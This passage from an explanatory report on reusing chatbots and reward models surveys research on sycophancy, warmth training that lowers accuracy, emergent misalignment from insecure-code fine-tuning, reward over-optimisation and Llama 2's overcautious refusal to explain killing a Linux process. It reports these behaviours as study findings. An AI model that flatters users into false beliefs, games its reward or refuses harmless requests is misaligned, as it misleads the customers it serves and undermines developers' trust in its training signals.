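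These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), and it says this reduced much of the harm. It began restoring the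 old version on Monday.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The trial with users had the same weakness as the new training signal, because both depended on whether people liked an answer soon after reading it. The language app company could make the same mistake if it trains a chatbot on customer ratings and then uses customer ratings to decide whether the chatbot is ready for support. OpenAI has since committed to treating problems of this kind as a reason to stop a launch, even when the trial data look good.

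### How warmth affects accuracy

Training a chatbot to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, even though a company might reasonably expect a friendly chatbot to be good at handling complaints. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Their study is closer to reuse than El and Zou's because they trained models for one quality and tested them on another.

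Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They tested the models on 500 questions each about general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 about conspiracy theories.

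The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues then repeated the questions with added remarks about the user's feelings, beliefs or relationship with the model.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in error rate from warmth training |
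|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 points |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 points |

Support customers often write messages like those in the last row. A subscriber might write that she is upset because the company kept charging her after she cancelled in March, when in fact she only deleted the app. But many such customers will be angry rather than sad, and anger did not significantly change how much warmth hurt performance. For an angry customer with no false belief, 7.43 points is a better guess than 11.9.

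The abstract gives a much larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. None of the averages in the table comes near 30, and the average for plain questions is below 10, so the abstract's range is a poor guide to the usual effect of warmth training. The high figures presumably come from particular models on particular kinds of question, though the article doesn't explain the range.

Even the average drops in accuracy can be large enough to change a decision. In the earlier example, the chatbot was right on 95% of sales questions, and letting it answer was worth £1.65, against £1 for handing over to a person. If warmth training lowered its accuracy by 7.43 points, letting it answer would be worth £1.13, still slightly more than a handover. If accuracy fell by 11.9 points, letting it answer would be worth only £0.82, and a person should take over. Accuracy may fall more or less on real sales questions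 than on questions about medicine, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

In one of several checks on whether warmth was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained another version of three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold: direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that a change of style alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, whose cold version needed a lower learning rate. The two styles may also differ in more than warmth. For example, cold replies are blunter, which may make it easier to contradict someone.

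Answer length explains little of the effect. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points when length was controlled for.

The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. So the models seem to have mostly kept their knowledge but become less likely to use it when the answer might disappoint. A company that checked a friendly chatbot only with standard tests could easily miss the problem.

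Instructions alone can have a similar effect. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm, accuracy usually fell less than it did with training, and the results varied more between models and tests. Accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model when the user stated a false belief.

The reason warmth would lower accuracy is still uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people soften hard truths when they want to be kind, so kind language and agreement occur together in the text models learn from. Human raters may also have rewarded warm answers over correct ones in earlier training. In either case, warmth training would strengthen a link the model already had. Other training methods might avoid the loss of accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that all warm models are less accurate.

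### Why people reward flattery

People prefer flattery, which gives companies a reason to keep flattering them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. Half of them, chosen at random, got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that did so less often. Another 804 people read about a made-up quarrel, with either a flattering or an unflattering reply.

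In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. But after the live chats, they were more convinced they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the made-up quarrels. The published version by Cheng and colleagues (2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

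A company that measured only ratings, trust and plans to return would therefore choose the flattering model. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether people came back, so their results don't show an effect on customer retention. Flattery may also be less popular in support than in personal advice. People can go for years without learning that they were wrong in a quarrel, but a subscriber who is told her refund is coming will find out within days if it isn't. A rating collected at the end of the chat would miss her reaction.

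People may also keep using a chatbot they have doubts about. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general chatbots for emotional support. Participants valued having someone to talk to immediately and without judgement. Some also described dependence and one-sided validation, but kept using the chatbots because other help was too expensive or hard to get. This kind of study can't show what caused the dependence, but it shows why a company shouldn't treat frequent use as proof that a chatbot is good for its users.

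Human ratings do not always teach models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences between answers. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects preferences from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was the correct response.

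The collections differed most when agreement was a mistake. For moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading model judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. A company that buys a fine-tuned model should therefore ask whether humans rated the training answers, who those raters were, and what they were instructed to look for.

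Scoring instructions can introduce flattery even without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write instructions for scoring answers on values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, using scores from a judge that followed the instructions.

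The researchers trained a model towards each of 20 values and compared it with one trained to do the opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained towards the values agreed wrongly in 39.9% of test cases on average, and those trained away from them in 36.9%. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. It had been only 0.34 points after 10 steps, so more training widened it. These effects are modest, given that the researchers chose the 20 values because they expected them to encourage flattery. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, "be supportive" is a likely instruction for a support chatbot, and the company should spell out that being supportive includes correcting a customer who has the wrong refund deadline.

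Information about the user can make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes had this effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, wrongful agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles described invented users, so a real customer file could have a different effect.

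### Damage far from the training task

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that an unwanted habit can have a much less obvious connection to the training than in the studies above. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The answers consisted only of code and never mentioned the flaws.

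As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it responded to a complaint about a husband by suggesting hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, it gave such harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

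The content of the training answers doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it, for instance for teaching, the broader problem did not appear. Training on secure code didn't cause it either. They hypothesize that the intent implied by the examples makes the difference, though they still regard the cause as an open question. On this view, a model that learns to harm unsuspecting users in one way may become more likely to harm them in other ways.

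A sales chatbot's training data may matter more than its job. Honest sales conversations give no obvious reason for concern, but conversations in which sellers deceive customers might. Training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice has also produced emergent misalignment, so the problem isn't limited to code.

Training an ordinary sales chatbot probably wouldn't have such dramatic effects. In follow-up work that Betley and colleagues discuss, at least 75% of the training examples had to contain insecure code before broad misalignment appeared. In El and Zou's experiment, fewer than 3% of sales pitches contained misrepresentations. The threshold could be different for sales data, but the gap is large. Most of the studies used training data written at least partly by other models, and weaker models rarely showed the effect. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not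 predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked for answers in a format like that of the training data. A reused sales chatbot may therefore behave well in a plain test but worse in the sales-chat format it was trained on. Further training on a small number of harmless examples reduced the problem considerably, even when the examples came from a different field. Training a sales chatbot on well-handled support conversations might remove some bad habits in the same way, though no study cited here has tried it.

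### Flattery or good listening?

A company that wants to remove flattery has to measure it first, and some common measures may penalise good manners. Consider two replies to a subscriber who thinks the app has charged her twice:

- "The second charge is correct. It is for your family plan."
- "I can see why two charges in one week looked like a mistake. The second one is for your family plan, so it is correct."

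In both replies, the chatbot tells her that she is wrong. In the second, it also shows that it has understood her complaint, which psychologists call conversational receptiveness. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that tests of "social sycophancy" often count receptiveness as giving in. These tests check for signs like validation, positive language and indirectness.

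The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Among replies that said the person was in the wrong, those that scored higher for social sycophancy were also more receptive, with a correlation of 0.64. The researchers then had a model rewrite human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

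In an experiment with 200 participants, rewriting human replies to be more receptive raised their quality ratings by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Rewriting AI replies raised their ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because they were already more receptive. Participants also thought that the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to the receptive version. Participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong had the same preferences, so they weren't just taking the person's side. The experiment didn't test whether anyone actually listened.

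This is a serious objection to tests that score tone, but it doesn't undermine most of the findings above. Ibrahim and colleagues measured wrong answers to questions with known answers, and a false medical claim is still false when it comes from a good listener. The misrepresentations El and Zou reported and the harmful advice Betley and colleagues reported are also problems of content. Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit endorsements of what the user had done, so the objection mostly doesn't affect their figures on how often models flatter.

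The objection does bear on why people preferred flattering answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Those answers gave a different verdict, but they may also have sounded more receptive, which could account for some of their 9% higher ratings. The objection also applies to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures on human preferences. Their scale counts a gentle correction as more agreeable than a harsh one, so a preference for gentle corrections would produce part of the same gap. It affects their figures on wrongful agreement less, because those depend on whether the user's claim deserved a challenge. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for GPT-4o, but the model urged users to act on impulse, which is hard to describe as good listening.

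Isley and colleagues suggest a measure of sycophancy that ignores tone. They give a model two accounts of the same quarrel, one in the user's words and one in a neutral third person, and compare how much it blames the user in each. The score is the share of cases in which the model blames the user more after reading the neutral account, plus half the share in which the blame is equal. A score of 0.5 means that, on average, the model doesn't favour the person telling the story. Three leading models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and an open Llama model scored 0.56. The test covers only one form of sycophancy, so the leading models may still show others.

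They also used this measure to test whether a model can become more receptive without giving in more. Instructing the models to be receptive raised the score from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agrees with Ibrahim and colleagues' results for warm system prompts. A two-step method worked better, in which the model wrote its answer as usual, then used a tool to rewrite it more receptively while keeping its judgement. Both models became much more receptive, and their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50.

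The language app company could do the same with complaints. Its chatbot would first decide from the payment records and the refund policy whether the company owes the customer money, and only then work on the wording. Working on the wording wouldn't fix a wrong decision, and Isley and colleagues tested the method only on moral advice. But staff could at least check the decision before a friendly tone makes a mistake harder to spot.

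## Reusing a reward model

The language app's reward model scores replies by how likely the user is to keep chatting. The support team could start using it today. Their chatbot would write 16 replies to each complaint, and the customer would see the highest-scoring one. Any fault in the scoring would then affect every complaint, including those about refunds.

### What a score means

The app's model learned from single labelled replies, but most reward models learn from pairs. A person reads two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x (here, the conversation so far) and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the scores r to fit

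P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers score 3 and 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. If they score the same, it is 50%.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose we add a number c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

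[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding a constant c(x) to the scores of all answers to a question x doesn't change any predicted preference between them, so the training data can't determine c(x). The answers to one question might score 3 and 2 and the answers to another 13 and 12, but the answer that scores 13 isn't necessarily better than the one that scores 3.

A reward model's average score can differ between kinds of prompt for reasons unrelated to quality. This does no harm when the company only compares answers to the same prompt, but it makes a fixed pass mark unreliable. Suppose the sales team sends any reply that scores above 2 and hands the rest to a person. That mark may have worked because sales replies happened to average 1. If the company uses the same mark for replies to complaints, and those happen to average 4, nearly all of them will pass,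 good or bad.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models, but the median score is meaningless if each model has its own c(x). They added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's scores so that the untrained chatbot's answers averaged 0. The company could do the same with support replies, which would make the scores easier to read, but the same replies would still rank highest.

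A model trained on single labelled replies doesn't have a free c(x), so a pass mark can have a definite meaning. If the app's engagement model is well calibrated, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the user sends enough further messages. The score doesn't measure whether the customer got her refund.

### Why choosing the best answer magnifies a mismatch

Writing n answers and sending the one with the highest score is called best-of-n sampling. Let R be a reply's score and V its value to the customer, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the replies the chatbot might write to one complaint. If R and V are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

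V = ρR + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of R. Choosing the reply with the highest R has no effect on Z, which still averages 0. The expected V of the chosen reply is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal variables.

| Replies to choose from | Expected maximum | Gain in value if ρ = 0.6 | Gain in value if ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
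| 4 | 1.03 | +0.62 | −0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +1.06 | −0.18 |
| 64 | 2.34 | +1.41 | −0.23 |

Suppose the correlation between the reward model's scores and reply quality is 0.6 in the source task and −0.1 in support. If the model selects the highest-scoring of 16 replies, the selected reply in the source task is on average about one standard deviation better than one picked at random. In support, it is on average slightly worse than one picked at random, and the company also pays for 15 extra replies. Generating more replies increases both effects.

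A correlation of −0.1 is hard to notice by reading a few examples. R and V rank two random replies the same way with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 70% for a correlation of 0.6 and 47% for −0.1. Staff who judged 50 pairs could probably tell a good reward model from a useless one, but they would need a thousand or more pairs to tell a useless model from a mildly harmful one.

R and V also have to be correlated among replies to the same prompt. Replies to easy questions may get both high scores and good outcomes, so R and V can be strongly correlated across all conversations even if the scores rank the replies to each question badly.

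The calculation leaves out several things. If the 16 replies are near copies of each other, the choice is among fewer distinct replies. An average also hides rare but serious errors, such as a wrong refund deadline that costs a customer £60. Most seriously, the calculation assumes that ρ is the same at every score, when the highest scores may go to odd replies that exploit a fault in the reward model. With a fixed ρ, selection either always helps or always harms, but experiments show that it can help at first and then do harm.

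### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues called this pattern over-optimisation. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

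The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the chatbot's ordinary ones. For best-of-n this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing from 16 answers gains 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and is down to 1.16 with 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried.

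Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, which helps explain why a company with a few hundred complaints would want to reuse an existing one.

Gao and colleagues considered whether random noise in the small model's scores could explain the fall. If the small model's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the calculation above applies with a positive ρ, and the gold score should never fall. Since it did, the errors must have been of some other kind.

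This experiment involved no reuse, because the small models learned from the same judge that later assessed the answers. A company that moves a reward model to another task faces over-optimisation as well as any change in what counts as a good answer. Training without a separate reward model doesn't solve over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern when chatbots learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and GPT-4 judged the results.

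Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the average gain can't exceed

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. They tested the predicted shape with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

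The quantity p matters for reuse because it reflects how much the old comparisons bear on new prompts. When M is 100,000 and K is large, reducing p from 1 to 0.01 lowers the limit by only 21%. So even if most of the old comparisons are about other topics, the handicap may be modest, as long as the people who made them wanted the same thing from an answer, which the theory assumes. If they wanted something else, collecting more of their comparisons won't help.

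### The objective mismatch argument

To train a chatbot from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict people's choices, train the chatbot to score higher on that model, and then test whether the chatbot is any good. Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that this process depends on unproven links between the steps, since success in one doesn't guarantee success in the next.

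Engineers commonly treat a rising reward as a sign that the chatbot is improving. They also assume that a reward model that predicts people's choices well is good to optimise, although reward models often agree with those choices on new pairs of responses only 60% to 75% of the time. The final tests may also cover little of what users will do. Lambert and Calandra blame such gaps for faults like the refusal of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

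The term "objective mismatch" comes from research on agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions. There, the model with the most accurate predictions isn't always the most useful one for the agent's task.

This is a position paper, with examples but no new experiment. An imperfect reward model can still be very useful, so the accuracy figure is less serious than it looks. In the calculation above, 70% agreement went with a correlation of 0.6 and a large gain. People also disagree with each other; in the summarisation data used in *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024), two people agreed about English summaries 63% of the time.

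But the argument is stronger for a reused reward model. Suppose every link held in the source task, so that a higher score did mean more engagement and the tests confirmed it. In customer support, the company has to replace those tests because it now wants solved problems. A rising score is still only evidence of engagement, and OpenAI's trouble with flattery showed that training on users' approval can make a chatbot worse in ways the usual tests miss.

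### Reward models that agree on old data but not on new answers

High accuracy on the original data also doesn't determine how a reward model will behave elsewhere. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in conversation, and writing summaries that are faithful to their source. For each task and model size, they started with five language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. They trained five reward models from each, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 in total.

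On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different first seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and helpful conversation.

Different choices may not matter if several of the 16 answers are about equally good. But models with other first seeds also gave the chosen answers much lower scores than the model that had chosen them did. The disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against one of the reward models, because the chatbot's answers moved further from the ones people had compared.

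Combining five reward models improved results, especially when the models were pretrained with different seeds, but it didn't remove errors that all five shared. Chatbots trained for faithful summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. If the language app company averaged five engagement models, it would probably get a steadier estimate of engagement, but all five would still give a low score to a reply that solved the problem and ended the chat.

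### From whole conversations to single replies

In customer support, a good reply may have no immediate benefit. Suppose a customer reports a failed payment. The chatbot can ask which card she used, which is worth 0 now but leads to a solution worth 10. It can also guess that her card has expired, which is worth 2 now because it sounds helpful. Guessing leads to later benefits worth 3 on average, for a total of 5, so asking is better.

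Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, examine which of these numbers a reward model learns. The usual theory is that people compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each. The score of a single reply is then its immediate reward, 0 for asking and 2 for guessing. To judge a whole conversation, a developer would add up

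r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later turns count. But the developers of ChatGPT and similar chatbots trained them to maximise the score of one reply at a time, which amounts to setting γ to 0. If the usual theory were right, this would teach a chatbot to guess.

Knox and colleagues think that people judge differently. On their account, a person considers how far each action falls short of the best one available, including what it leads to. This is the optimal advantage,

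A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q* is the total value of taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly afterwards, and V* is the total value of acting perfectly from the start. Asking about the card has an advantage of 10 − 10 = 0, and guessing has 5 − 10 = −5. Scores of this kind already take the future into account, so choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is the right policy. That would explain why training on single replies has worked so well.

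If this is right, moving from long-run goals to single replies is less of a problem than it seems, as long as the goal stays the same. But an advantage is always relative to a goal. Someone who compares sales replies with a purchase in mind will consider how each reply affects the chance of a later purchase, so the resulting scores measure progress toward a sale, not toward solving a complaint.

Using a reward model trained on single replies to score whole conversations brings back the problem of the unknown constant. Suppose the company wants to improve customer retention by training its chatbot on the total score of each conversation. If the constant adds 0.5 to every reply, a conversation with ten replies gets 5 extra points and one with two replies gets 1, so the training rewards longer conversations. A constant of −0.5 would reward ending conversations early.

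Knox and colleagues found such biases in simulations where an agent moved around a small grid. If the agent could collect a positive total by going round in circles, adding up the scores was much more likely to do worse than choosing the best action at each step. The problem shrank when the comparisons included what happens after a task ends, with a reward of 0. The preferences in these simulations came from a formula, and the part about chatbots reinterprets existing methods, so the size of the bias in real conversations is unknown.

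### Moving to another language or topic

Reward models can work well in a language they weren't trained for. Wu and colleagues trained them on people's judgments in one language and used them to improve a model's answers in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and on open-ended conversation in English, Spanish and Russian. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's answers to the original's more than 70% of the time.

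The obvious alternative to reusing a reward model is to translate the judgments and train a new one on them. In summarization, across all 30 pairs of different languages, summaries chosen by the reused model beat the original model's 58.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those chosen by a model trained on translated judgments. A language model compared the summaries, and its verdicts matched people's about as often as people agree with each other.

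Sometimes a reward model from another language did better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that each reward model learns some accidental quirks, such as giving certain words higher scores. A Spanish chatbot can exploit quirks about Spanish words but gains little from quirks about English ones. They found only a small difference when they looked for such quirks directly, so the explanation is tentative. The languages were also fairly well resourced, and they expect worse results on tasks where quality depends on culture.

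*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method meant to improve transfer. It needs labelled pairs from the source domain and unlabelled text from the target domain. One part of the model learns to tell source text from target text using the model's internal features. The rest learns to score the source pairs correctly while making the two domains' features as hard to tell apart as possible. The scores should then depend only on features that both domains share.

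| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Tidy text to messy internet posts (accuracy) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten safety examples to a large set of the same kind (accuracy) | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long student essays (correlation with human marks) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as a model trained on labels in the target language. But for essays it closed little of the gap, and two simpler methods slightly beat it on another measure of correlation. Marking an essay presumably involves things, such as structure, that don't come up in a short argument, and the source labels contain no information about them.

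### When the preference itself changes

In the successful reuses across languages, people wanted the same thing from the text in each language, which is often not the case when a business reuses a reward model. A summary that leaves out the main point, for example, is bad in both English and Turkish. If the language app company had a reward model for good support replies in English, these results would be a good reason to try it in Portuguese.

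A good answer to a message can become a bad one when the objective changes. If a subscriber writes "I want to cancel", a friendly question about her learning goals is a good reply for engagement, but for support she should get the link to cancel. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) lists style, topic and the implicit criteria behind people's preferences as ways two domains can differ. The studies of languages mostly changed style and topic.

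DIAL's theory makes the dependence explicit. Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + (k/2) × W,

where W is a measure of the distance between source text and target text, and k limits how sharply the score can change as the text changes. Both errors in the proof refer to the same true reward function. Bringing the two kinds of text closer together reduces the last term, but if people want something different in the target task, the guarantee no longer applies. Unlabelled complaints can't reveal the change either, since they show what customers write and not which reply is better.

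The row with ten examples is more encouraging for a company with a new objective, because those examples came from the target task. A few labelled pairs of support replies, together with plenty of unlabelled ones, might help a lot. The safety data was probably easy, since a model with full labels got everything right, so complaints may need many more labelled pairs.

### Unfamiliar prompts and competing tasks

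Even when the objective stays roughly the same, methods that prevent over-optimisation on familiar prompts can fail on new ones. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one collection of preferences and used them on prompts from another. One existing method improved the gold score in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n sampling the gold score fell as the number of answers rose towards 405. Another method, which scores quality and length separately, helped slightly in best-of-n sampling but hurt in reinforcement learning.

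Zhang and colleagues got better results in both by also training the model to predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and verbosity, so that an answer can't earn a high score through one quality alone. Their gold judge was trained on the second collection of preferences, so its standards may have differed somewhat from those of the reward models. The failures could therefore come partly from a difference in preferences, not only from unfamiliar prompts.

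A company with no separate reward model might use a tuned chatbot as one. If the chatbot learned from pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on the comparisons without a reward model, its implied score for a reply is

β × log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)],

where P and P₀ are the probabilities under the chatbot and its parent, and β is a constant. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared such scores with those of ordinary reward models. On familiar data neither was better, with the ordinary model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets both became less accurate, but the ordinary model was ahead in over 90%. The average difference was 3% and the largest 7%. The sales chatbot is therefore a poor choice of judge for support replies, even before considering that its training rewarded sales.

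Perhaps the company could train one reward model for both jobs. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied how well maths, code and safety coexist in a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The model critiques two answers before choosing one. The table shows its benchmark accuracy as the researchers added each subject to the training.

| Training | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
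| Maths | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Maths and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Maths, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training the model on maths helped it with code, probably because both require checking a chain of steps, but made it worse at judging safety. Adding the other subjects then made it somewhat worse at maths. These losses were small compared with the gains, and Su and colleagues reduced them by training a specialist for each subject and then teaching one model to imitate all three, which raised average scores by around 5% relative to mixed training.

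Sales and support would conflict more directly. Judging safety as well doesn't change whether a proof is correct, but the best reply to "I want to cancel" depends on the job. If half the training pairs rank a discount above cancellation instructions and the other half rank it below, the pairwise formula fits best when both replies have the same score. The reward model would then be useless for either job on messages where the two jobs need different replies. Including the job in x, for example as a line that says "support", would let the scores differ. Training two models would also work.

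### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

A company choosing a ready-made reward model will probably look at its score on a public benchmark. How useful that score is depends on how the company plans to use the model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, and the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results.

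The benchmark predicted results much less accurately for reinforcement learning. In training runs with 17 reward models, it could be used to identify the bad ones. But reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots, as long as the reward model suited the training run. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different parent model than the chatbot or had learned from different prompts, even for some reward models near the top of the benchmark.

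Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse a good reward model's recipe rather than the finished model. This advice is also sound for the language app company, which could follow the same recipe with support data.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the chatbot trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different chatbots. In the study of languages by Wu and colleagues, reward accuracy barely predicted which source languages would work best, with a rank correlation of 0.1. One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that during training a reward model scores the current chatbot's answers to the training prompts, and both the answers and the prompts may differ a lot from those in the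 benchmark.

The correlation of 0.87 does show that accuracy can be informative, but Malik and colleagues' 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a correlation easier to detect. Their benchmark and tests also both mostly reward correct answers, and neither measures whether a customer's complaint gets solved. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took the most direct approach in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained chatbots with different reward models, had the public compare the chatbots, and looked for the low-compute measures that best predicted the results. A company would have to do this with its own customers' problems.

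### Keeping engagement as a minor signal

The company could also keep the engagement score but give it less influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers used a model of people's preferences as the main reward and predictions of user behaviour only as a supplement. They did this because the behaviour data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Han and colleagues combined their prediction of heart reactions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

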